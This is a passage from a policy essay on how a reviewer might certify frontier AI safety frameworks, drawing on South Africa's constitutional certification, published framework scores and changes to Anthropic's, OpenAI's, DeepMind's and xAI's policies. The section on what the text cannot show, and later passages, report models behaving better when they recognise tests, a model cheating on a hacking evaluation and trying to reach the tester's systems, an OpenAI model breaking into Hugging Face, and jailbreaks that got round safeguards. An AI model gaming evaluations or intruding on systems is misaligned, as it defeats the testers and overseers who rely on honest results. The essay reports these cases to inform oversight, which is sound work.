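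A frontier developer could make a reasonable case for the same treatment. Any framework written in ordinary language will contain some ambiguity that a hostile reviewer could find. If reviewers refused to certify every framework with an ambiguity, companies would pack their frameworks with definitions, which would make them harder for engineers to follow.

The developer's best argument for a favourable reading is that the reading could also bind the developer. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards if a model gives "substantial help" with a biological weapon. The reviewer could certify it on the understanding that "substantial help" includes saving an expert several months of work. If the law made that understanding binding, the developer would be held to this stronger promise and could not later say it had meant only help for beginners.

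However, most of the reasons for favouring the Assembly do not apply to a company. A company has no voters whose choice the reviewer should respect, and it can quickly rewrite an unclear sentence. It may even prefer to leave the sentence unclear. Courts in many countries interpret an unclear contract clause against the party that drafted it, particularly where the other party could not negotiate the wording, as when someone buys insurance. The people a model might harm have even less influence over a framework. After certification, the company's own staff would be the first to interpret the framework, and they may be under pressure to launch and would be tempted to choose the less demanding meaning.

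The case against the company is stronger, mainly because its reviewer, unlike the Court, can ask which meaning the developer intends and require the text to state it before certification. A developer that intends the compliant meaning loses nothing by writing it down, so a refusal would give the reviewer good reason to think that the ambiguity was deliberate. The reviewer would then need favourable readings only for slips that nobody could exploit, such as an obvious misprint.

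Unclear criteria are different, because the developer didn't write them and can't correct them. It would be unfair if a developer learned only when it was refused certification that the reviewer had read a phrase more strictly than it had. But a lenient reading would weaken the criterion for every developer. An advance opinion of the kind section 71(4) allowed would give the developer fair warning without lowering the standard.

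### Weighing the provinces' powers

Principle XVIII.2, which barred any substantial reduction in the provinces' powers, needed a different method because the judges had to compare two constitutions. They called this comparison their most difficult question. Provincial government took up about half of the judgment, according to the summary by the Constitutional Court of South Africa.

The judges began by matching each provincial power in the new text with its equivalent in the interim Constitution and asking whether it had grown or shrunk. They weighted each material change by the power's importance and added up the results. If the provinces had lost power overall, the judges then considered everything that had stayed the same, because a loss that looks large on its own may be small compared with the whole.

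| Area | Main change in the new text | The Court's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Representation in Parliament | A National Council of Provinces replaced the Senate | No measurable change |
| Provincial constitutions | Almost none | No change |
| Money and taxes | Firmer taxing powers, but no exclusive right to tax gambling | No material change |
| Subjects for provincial laws | Gains such as libraries and ambulances; losses such as teacher training | Marginal loss |
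| Local government | More independence for municipalities | Some loss |
| Traditional leaders | Parliament would set the framework for their pay | No marked loss |
| Police | No veto over the appointment of provincial commissioners, and no direct control of them | Significant loss |
| Conflicts with national laws | National laws could prevail more easily | A weaker position for the provinces |
| Public service | The Commission's powers were missing | Impossible to judge |

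The provinces' losses over police, tertiary education, local government and traditional leaders were not substantial, even when the judges added them together. But the judges also counted section 146, which decided whether a national or a provincial law would prevail when both governments could legislate. It let national laws prevail on a wider ground, "the interests of the country as a whole", and presumed certain national laws to be necessary unless a province proved otherwise. These rules weakened the provinces across all the subjects they shared with Parliament. Added to the other losses, they made the reduction in provincial power substantial, so the text failed.

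The judges admitted that the evaluation was partly subjective and that the Assembly might be better placed to make it. Earlier in the judgment, they had called the exercise "ultimately" objective. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because no rule set how to weigh control of the police against control of ambulance services. Different judges could have weighed the same changes differently and certified the text.

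Still, the Court's reasoning was clear enough for the drafters to use. Counsel for the Constitutional Assembly concluded that the text would have satisfied Principle XVIII.2 without the two changes in section 146, provided that the missing powers of the Public Service Commission did not reduce provincial power too much. He could therefore advise the Assembly to replace one clause and delete another instead of renegotiating every provincial power. He could not have given that advice if the judges had announced only that the provinces had too little power overall.

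The same method could apply to a criterion that no version of a framework be substantially weaker than the last. The reviewer would match each safeguard with its predecessor, weigh the changes and explain which ones decided the result. It should do this separately for each kind of catastrophe, because gains don't always offset losses. New planning powers may partly compensate a province for losing control of its police, but better safeguards against cyberattacks don't make up for weaker safeguards against biological weapons.

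Section 146 also suggests that a reviewer should give more weight to a clause that affects every safeguard than to a change to any one of them. A company might keep all its safeguards but add a clause letting executives suspend any of them once a competitor has released a similar model. A list of safeguards would show no loss, but the new clause would weaken them all, much as section 146 weakened the provinces' shared powers.

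Finally, the Court refused to count merely possible gains for the provinces. The Assembly's lawyers argued that the National Council of Provinces would strengthen the provinces. The judges agreed that it might, but considered this too speculative to support certification. A developer that drops a working safeguard because it expects to build a better one should likewise get no credit for the replacement until it works.

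## Testing real safety frameworks against published criteria

Outside researchers have scored safety frameworks against detailed published criteria, though no regulator has yet put one through a test like the Constitutional Court's. The most thorough study, which Stelling and colleagues released in December 2025 and later revised, covers twelve companies. They set out to measure the frameworks rather than pass or refuse them, but their score table is detailed enough to show what certification would have done.

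### How the twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and five co-authors. Three of those six also worked on the scoring, so the team was partly applying its own standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the decisions. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to criteria they thought more important.

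Each criterion has a checklist. For example, to define a risk tolerance, a framework must state the most risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A score of 0 percent means the framework doesn't mention the topic, 10 percent that it barely mentions it, 50 percent that it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, 75 percent that it covers it well, and 100 percent that its coverage is exemplary. A company that writes "may consider" scores lower than one that writes "will".

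One researcher scored the frameworks on identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored them on governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores. The team says it kept revising until disagreements were minimal, but it reports no statistic on agreement between raters. That would have required at least two people to score the same frameworks on the same criteria without seeing each other's scores. The researchers did publish a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so a reader can dispute any of them. They also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. G42 may have deserved its place, but in a certification a reviewer with that connection would have had to withdraw.

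Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also found that a hypothetical framework combining the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

Three areas were especially weak. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes, was 6 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

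The companies could fix some of these weaknesses sooner than others. The combined framework would have scored 75 percent on governance, against a median of 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that lacks them could adopt practices that already exist. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined framework would have scored only 39 percent, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do some of what the criteria require. A certifying body could reasonably demand good governance at once and phase in numerical limits on risk.

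### Other ratings

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in July 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Its section on frameworks has the same four headings as the 65-criteria study, but only one indicator under each. Seven experts graded the companies, choosing their own weights. The institute published the averages but kept the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed.

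The table sets the institute's grades for frameworks beside the percentages from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating | Treating | Governing | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | Not graded |
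| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | Not graded |
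| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | Not graded |

The two ratings rank the five companies they share in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one percentage point apart in the older study. A third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues explain the gap by noting that other raters also count things like published research, while their own rating covers only what a framework commits the company to do.

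The more important disagreement is over how good the best frameworks are. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a respectable B-, but the study gave it only 34 percent. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. A grade also depends on what the grader counts as full marks. The institute even gave a D- for frameworks to the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one and so would have given a certifying reviewer nothing to assess.

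METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the same twelve frameworks without scoring them. This avoids arguments about how to weight the criteria, but leaves readers to decide whether any of the frameworks is adequate.

### A score and a certificate

A weighted score lets a company make up for a bad passage with good ones elsewhere. One criterion requires a company to commit to stopping development if it can't put the necessary safeguards in place. This criterion carries 3.25 percent of the total weight, so a framework that omitted this commitment but was otherwise perfect would score almost 97 percent. Under a rule like section 71(2), a reviewer would have to refuse to certify it.

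If certification had required passing every criterion, all twelve frameworks would have failed, however low the pass mark. Only one of the 780 scores is 100 percent, for Anthropic's schedule of evaluations. With a pass mark of 75 percent on each criterion, Anthropic and OpenAI would each have met 11 of the 65. Even if mentioning a criterion's subject were enough to pass it, Anthropic would have failed 12 criteria, and every company would have failed the same three, because none stated its risk tolerance entirely in numbers, justified its departures from other industries' norms on acceptable risk, or promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

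A company could correct that last omission with one sentence, but doing so would raise its score in the study by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is almost no incentive. If a strict rule allowed the same omission to block certification, the company would probably add the sentence within a week.

Using all 65 criteria this way would be unfair, though, because Stelling and colleagues call them an aspirational benchmark, whereas the Constitutional Principles were minimum requirements. A legislature would need a shorter list, and might start with the 26 criteria on which at least one company already scored 75 percent or more, since those scores show that such commitments can be put in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI would still have missed 15 each, but they could have copied much of the missing text from competitors. Even this list calls for some caution, because companies outside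 the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers note that a company with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

### A worked example

Anthropic's framework makes a good test case because the company publishes every version with a list of changes. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The policy is voluntary. Where laws such as SB 53 require something different, Anthropic addresses those requirements in separate documents, which a reviewer acting under a statute would also have to read.

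Such a reviewer would first have to work out which sentences are commitments. A central table in the policy has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally", so only its own plans should count towards compliance. The three criteria below are illustrations, and no regulator has adopted them.

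**Presence: the developer must commit to letting outside reviewers publish their findings without interference.** Finding: the policy complies.

This is one of the criteria on which all twelve companies scored zero. In version 3.4, Anthropic says that external reviewers must protect confidential information but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish". The clause expressly covers criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review. The wording is firm, and the exception for confidential information is reasonable.

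However, Anthropic rarely has to hire such reviewers, who examine the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are. An external review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, asks for one. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise for a long time without commissioning a review, and it would still meet a criterion that requires only the promise. Legislators who want regular reviews would have to require them separately.

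Under the definiteness criterion, two informed outsiders with the same evidence should usually agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold for automated research does not meet this criterion.

Anthropic will treat this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means progress at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and it is plausible that automation caused much of the increase.

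Some of this is precise. Anthropic explains, for example, that if a normal year's progress were equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to multiplying it by 81. But the policy doesn't name a measure of overall AI capability, and no one can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI's help. Two outsiders could easily agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic writes in the list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

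This threshold also defines a "highly capable" model, so its vagueness affects when an external review is compulsory and when Anthropic's promises to delay development apply.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that a precise threshold might measure the wrong thing. If so, it could keep the broad definition and add a simpler trigger that takes effect earlier, such as a fixed share of research tasks that its models complete without help. The policy already suggests adding thresholds that are easier to measure.

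**Comparison: no version may be substantially weaker than the one before it.** Finding: version 3.4 complies, though not comfortably.

Anthropic lists five changes from version 3.3. The only clear improvement is that the company must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, which it had already done in its previous report. Two other changes matter little. A report may now describe the company's position as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and several external reviewers may split a report as long as someone reads each part.

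The other two changes weaken the policy. Anthropic used to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular security clearance, but now it only has to share them with at least 200 employees. The company relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much. But 200 readers would probably include a few who would object, and the rest of the cleared staff still get a version with few redactions.

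Anthropic also clarified its threshold for automated research. It now says that there is no dramatic acceleration if AI tools make research much faster than it would otherwise have been but something else keeps overall progress from speeding up. The threshold would still apply if models could replace the company's researchers, so the safeguard is narrower but mostly intact. A stricter reviewer might weigh these changes differently, as other judges might have done with the provinces' powers.

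The policy meets two of the three criteria, which might earn it a decent score. But it would fail under a certification rule, and Anthropic would have to rewrite one threshold.

### Weakening over several versions

The result would have been different if the reviewer had compared Anthropic's policy with an older version. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to delay only in limited circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all its closest competitors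 have strong safety measures. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

Version 3.0 would almost certainly have failed the comparative criterion. It introduced the Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals, but neither replaces a promise to stop. However, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the old promise was weaker than its reputation, because the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A reviewer would have to compare the two texts, including their exceptions.

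Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a developer who pauses alone may let less careful companies set the pace. This argument is serious, but it is much weaker if the law holds every major developer to the same rule. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. Competitors in countries without such a law would remain a problem.

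Other companies have also weakened their frameworks, often with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The earlier version said, as an example, that AI research would cross a threshold if it accelerated to twice the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later version refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind also replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. The final version of xAI's framework, published in August 2025, also dropped the specific capability thresholds in an earlier draft. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

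A reviewer who compares each version of a framework only with the previous one could miss a gradual weakening. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in under five months, and a company could weaken its framework four times in that period, each time by too little to fail the review. The reviewer should therefore also compare each new version with the one in force a year earlier.

### What the text cannot show

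Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether frameworks describe certain processes, not whether those processes are any good. A technical expert might notice from a framework's text that a threshold is too high, but other problems don't appear in the text.

A framework may require a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so a good result is weak evidence of how it acts in ordinary use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

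Models can also distort tests of their abilities by cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. It did no damage, but such cheating can make a model look more capable than it is if testers don't notice. A reviewer could confirm that a framework requires hacking tests without learning whether models cheat on them.

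A promise of safeguards also doesn't show that they work. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the institute's findings from December 2025. Its testers got around the safeguards of every system they tried, though the safeguards were improving quickly. The time it took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. Two companies could therefore describe their filters in identical words even if one company's filters took forty times as long to defeat.

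A company may also fail to follow its own policy. Stelling and colleagues record that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety documentation its framework called for. In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The public learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them. Anthropic also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work, which may have been sensible.

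Anthropic now hires a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures made the models safe. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also says it met a goal for testing its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal required Anthropic's own methods to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. That was specific enough for an outsider to check, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

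UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. Reviewers cannot do any of this by reading a framework.

### Why review the text at all

Sceptics can go further and argue from this evidence that certifying a text may do harm. A company with good lawyers could get a certificate for promises it did not intend to keep, and the public might take the certificate to mean its models were safe. Stelling and colleagues accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. They also think flexible wording suits a framework whose main purpose is to help a company learn, since nobody yet knows which practices work best.

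Certification can create false confidence, but so can vague frameworks, and these frameworks already have legal effects. If a company has promised only to act "as appropriate", an attorney general or an auditor may find nothing to enforce. A reviewer who rejected such promises would give them specific commitments to check.

Reviewing a text also takes relatively little work, and the reviewer can raise objections without access to a model, even before the company has trained the model at issue. For the 65-criteria study, four researchers scored and checked twelve frameworks totalling just over 100 pages. Testing a single model's safeguards takes specialists, access to the model and a lot of computing power, and someone has to repeat the work for the next model.

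Publishing frameworks also helps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and that such frameworks helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it.

Finally, a reviewer can stop a company from quietly deleting a promise that would later become inconvenient. Under Google DeepMind's earlier framework, if AI had doubled the pace of the company's research, an inspector could have cited the framework's figure as evidence that the company had crossed its own threshold. The later version drops that figure, so DeepMind can argue about what "historical rates" means.

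## Whether the reviewer sees the drafting history

Comparing Google DeepMind's two frameworks shows that the company removed a figure from its threshold for AI research, but not why. The explanation may be in the drafting history, meaning the earlier drafts, minutes, advice and reasons behind a text. The Constitutional Court certified South Africa's constitution without investigating how the Assembly had reached its decisions, and a reviewer of safety frameworks would have to decide whether to do the same.

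### What the Court left out of account

In its first judgment, the Court held that it had no power to comment on the Assembly's methods unless they breached the interim Constitution's rules for adopting the text. Nobody alleged such a breach, so the judges could set aside the complaints about secrecy and ignored submissions, although one objector argued that ignoring submissions infringed a constitutional right. The judges added that they were not "practically able" to investigate such complaints.

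Objectors already knew much of the drafting history, however, because the Assembly's published drafts had included alternative wordings for provisions still in dispute. The main gap in their knowledge was the final stage of drafting, because the parties settled some of the most contentious provisions only shortly before the vote.

A curious judge could have read much more in the Constitutional Assembly's archive. Its *Constitutional Committee Sub-committee Documentation* (1996) for a meeting on 5 March includes a draft Bill of Rights and two expert memoranda on when the state may limit rights. Three weeks later, according to the Assembly's *Political Party Discussions, Bill of Rights* (1996), party negotiators received an analysis of submissions and another memorandum on the limitation clause. The Assembly's *Report on the Interpretation of the Bill of Rights* lists which parties made submissions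 to the committee and records some of their views.

When the Human Rights Committee of South Africa objected to the limitation clause, the judges dismissed the objection by looking at foreign constitutions and their own earlier judgments, without citing the memoranda. They had to decide whether the clause protected rights well enough, and the drafters' reasons for the wording could not affect that protection.

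### The one criterion about process

Principle II did require the judges to ask what the drafters had done. The Assembly had to write the Bill of Rights after giving "due consideration" to the fundamental rights in the interim Constitution, but it did not have to match them. The Assembly's executive director, Hassen Ebrahim, swore in an affidavit that it had done so. No objector disputed this, and the judges dealt with the matter in a footnote.

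One official's word is weak evidence, but the circumstances made it credible. The National Party and the Democratic Party had helped to draft the text and then opposed its certification. If the Assembly had never discussed the interim rights, both parties would have known and would have had good reason to tell the Court.

A developer's affidavit would deserve less trust, because most of the people who could contradict it work for the developer. Those employees would need a safe way to contact the reviewer before their silence could count as agreement. "Due consideration" is also easy to satisfy, since a company can consider a warning briefly and reject it. A criterion for frameworks could require the developer to state which warnings it considered and why it rejected any of them.

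### Using history to interpret the criteria

South Africa's Constitutional Court was more willing to use the history of the principles themselves. A footnote in the first judgment directs readers to the 1993 technical committee's reports, which trace how the proposals developed. A year earlier, the Court had explained when such material could guide interpretation, in *The State versus T Makwanyane and M Mchunu* (1995), which struck down the death penalty for murder.

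The interim Constitution prohibited "cruel, inhuman or degrading" punishment but did not mention execution. The Attorney General of the Witwatersrand argued that its framers had therefore left the issue to Parliament. In the leading opinion, Arthur Chaskalson reviewed the debates before and during the negotiations. In 1991, for instance, the South African Law Commission had moved to what it called a "Solomonic solution", which left the decision to a constitutional court. Chaskalson concluded that the framers' silence was deliberate.

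Chaskalson accepted background material if it was clear, undisputed and relevant to why the framers had included a provision or left it out. The technical committees' reports could qualify, because they resembled the preparatory papers that international tribunals use to interpret treaties. He was more cautious about comments from individual participants, however prominent, because so many people had shaped the text. The Constitutional Court of South Africa did not decide how far judges could use such material to interpret ordinary statutes.

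These conditions would work well for AI criteria. If a criterion used the word "substantial", the reviewer could consult published drafts and explanatory notes to find out what the word was meant to cover, and developers could read the same documents before writing their frameworks. The conditions fit a developer's own papers badly, because people outside the company haven't seen them and so can't dispute them. Chaskalson's reason for discounting what individuals said is also weaker in a company, where one executive may have the final say. A message from a chief executive asking staff to raise a threshold before a launch would reveal more than a speech by one of the Assembly's 490 members.

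### What developers must disclose

Developers draft their frameworks in private and publish the finished versions. Some, such as Anthropic, add their own list of changes. A company can't easily hide a change by leaving it off the list, because anyone with both versions can compare them, but hiding the reason for a change is much easier.

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its safety framework and the justification for it. The California Legislature did not define "material" or specify how detailed the justification must be. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the Act has no similar rule for earlier drafts, so the company may have deleted them by the time anyone questions a change.

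The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which probably covers a dishonest justification. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company truthfully says it changed a threshold to make it clearer, but leaves out that its next model would have crossed the old one. The Attorney General might call that misleading, but would need the company's internal records to prove it.

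The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a log of how and why they changed their frameworks, with version numbers and dates. The AI Office receives this log with the full framework, while the public may see only a summary. European officials could also obtain some of the drafting history through the Commission's power to demand documents.

### Changes shortly before a release

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the standard. Its policy required this set of security measures for models above a certain level of capability. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the standard no longer covered the risk of theft by insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.

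Two explanations are plausible. Anthropic's security staff may have concluded that no company could reliably stop an employee who needs such access to do their job, in which case the old wording was too strong. Or the company may have found that it could not meet the old standard in time and changed the standard instead of delaying the launch. The change is public, but the two texts are consistent with either explanation.

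OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is less suspicious than it first looks. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and was pausing some work on it. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the policy that defined "critical". A reviewer would have been right to wonder whether OpenAI was about to move the threshold.

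However, OpenAI had good reasons to revise the policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* points to the early evidence about Astra and to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), most of the framework dated from December 2023, and OpenAI thought it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI had also started requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which added about 20 percent to the computing they needed.

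Then, on 1 September, the company announced that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level and that the designation requires stronger safeguards. So OpenAI did not avoid the designation by redefining it. The announcements do not show whether the rewritten policy would demand less elsewhere, for example in the safeguards a critical model needs before release. A reviewer could check that by comparing the old and new texts.

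The two cases suggest that the timing of a change before a launch is a good reason to ask questions but poor evidence of bad faith. Companies learn the most about their frameworks when they apply them to a new model, which is also when they have the most to gain from weakening them. A complete ban on changes before a launch would have stopped OpenAI from strengthening its policy after a serious incident.

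### Whether the history should count

The main argument for ignoring the drafting history is that the public must be able to rely on the text. If a reviewer certified a vague promise because private minutes showed that managers meant it strictly, outsiders would not know what the company had agreed to do. The managers might leave, and their successors would have only the text, as would an attorney general enforcing the framework.

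A company's motive also doesn't determine whether a safeguard is adequate. A developer might adopt a good threshold for cynical reasons, or a dangerous one after months of honest debate. If the reviewer judged the debate, developers with well-kept minutes would have an advantage over those with better safeguards.

Seeing the drafting history can help the reviewer because a framework's text often depends on facts only the developer knows. Suppose a company lets its filters miss 5 percent of dangerous requests instead of 1 percent, and explains that catching more would block too much legitimate research. The reviewer can't judge that explanation from the text alone. An internal memo might show that the company's own experts thought 1 percent was achievable, and that executives chose 5 percent so that a nearly finished model, whose filters had missed 4 percent, would meet the standard.

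Which argument is stronger depends mostly on the criteria. If the law allowed filters to miss no more than 1 percent, the reviewer could refuse the framework without knowing how the company had chosen 5 percent. The drafting history matters when the law lets the developer choose a figure and justify it, because the reviewer then has to assess the justification. California's law and the EU's Code both leave much of that choice to developers.

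A reviewer could therefore use the drafting history to test a developer's reasons, but not to make up for unclear wording in the framework. If the minutes showed that a vague promise had a strict meaning, the reviewer would tell the company to write that meaning into the framework. If they showed that a stated reason was false, the reviewer would treat the choice it was meant to support as unjustified. Legislators would have to authorise this by making an honest justification one of the criteria. Otherwise, the reviewer would be punishing a developer for bad motives even though its framework complied.

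### Five levels of access

The Constitutional Court relied mostly on **the text alone**, comparing it with the interim Constitution where Principle XVIII.2 required it. This level of disclosure doesn't discourage candour or expose trade secrets, since the developer was going to file the text anyway. A reviewer who also had the previous version would have noticed Anthropic's exclusion of insiders and could have asked whether it was a substantial weakening. But a developer can change a threshold for one reason and defend it with another, and the reviewer will have nothing to check the defence against.

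**A public record of changes with reasons** gives outsiders something to challenge. The company needs little candour to publish one because it chooses the wording, although it may have to withhold a reason that would reveal a security weakness. Choosing the wording also lets a company game the record, since almost any change can pass as a "clarification", the term Anthropic used when it narrowed its threshold for automated research in version 3.4.

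Set questions would make evasion harder. For every weakened requirement, the developer could be required to state whether it was training or testing a model that the old wording would have affected, and when it expected to release that model. Similarly, medical researchers who register a trial state in advance what they will measure, and the public registry records later changes, so readers can see whether the researchers switched to a measure that made the treatment look better.

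**A sworn statement** exposes the person who makes it to punishment for lying. It suits factual questions, such as who approved a change and what test results they had seen. It could also settle disputes about a company's organisation. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team remained. If a framework gives such a team a role, a reviewer needs to know whether the team exists. An officer of the company could state under oath who belongs to it and what authority they have.

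The burden on the company is small. Legal privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers but not the underlying facts, so an officer can usually give a date or a test result without disclosing legal advice. The obvious way to cheat is to choose a signatory who knows very little. A good-faith exception like the one in SB 53 would then protect an officer who had not been told the truth. The law should therefore require the officer to describe their enquiries and the head of safety to sign too.

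**Confidential inspection of drafts and minutes** is the first of these levels at which the reviewer could distinguish between the two explanations for Anthropic's change. If staff had argued in a security memo months earlier that the insider requirement was unrealistic, that would support the innocent explanation. If someone had written in early May that the company would miss its launch date under the old wording, that would support the other. The reviewer could also see which options the company rejected and whether its experts objected.

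Showing the reviewer the drafting history would harm candour most. Employees who expect a regulator to read their comments may stop writing down doubts that the company needs to hear to make good decisions. American freedom of information law lets government agencies withhold many internal deliberations for this reason. A developer that wanted to game an inspection could also move sensitive discussions to phone calls, copy lawyers into routine messages to claim privilege, or write minutes for the reviewer's benefit. Interviewing staff and requiring developers to keep drafts and written advice for several years would help.

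Legal privilege is a more technical obstacle. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a regulator its lawyers' advice can no longer withhold that advice from people who sue it. Congress solved this for banks in 2006 by letting them share privileged documents with their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A certification law could do the same for AI developers, or exclude legal advice from the inspection.

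Trade secrets are easier to protect because the reviewer can read the records on the company's premises. California already keeps some sensitive material confidential. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from SB 53's public disclosure requirements and had companies send the state confidential summaries instead. The law restricts reports about internal use to officials with a specific need to know. Inspecting a whole drafting history would expose more than these summaries do, so the reviewer should ask only for records about the change in question.

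Developers may also begin to produce better records for their own purposes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its practices. A safety argument that a company wrote when it made a decision would be better evidence than an explanation it wrote after a reviewer asked for one.

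**Evaluators placed inside the company** could hear discussions that never reach the minutes. Under AB 1, California would assign such evaluators to large developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan argues that the public cannot depend on companies' willingness to share information, because much of what it knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports.

Evaluators would also notice problems that no drafting record contains. Constantin reports that the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was running without the new monitoring because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. An evaluator on site might have asked about this before the incident. The company's minutes would have been little help, since people rarely record dangers they haven't thought of.

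This level puts the most trade secrets at risk, because an evaluator who works in the building will learn about products and research unrelated to the framework. Managers could keep evaluators away from important decisions by holding the real discussion before the official meeting. Evaluators may also come to identify with the people they see every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at operating plants, normally limits them to seven years at one site. AI evaluators would probably need to move much sooner, since there are few frontier developers and their staff know one another.

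An evaluator who has commented on a draft framework should not help decide whether to certify it, any more than a consultant who advised the company on it.

### Making the motive matter less

Legislators could avoid many arguments about motive by controlling when a weaker requirement takes effect. A developer could strengthen its framework at any time, but a weaker requirement would apply only to models whose training began after the reviewer certified the change. Moving a threshold that a nearly finished model was about to cross would then not help the company release that model.

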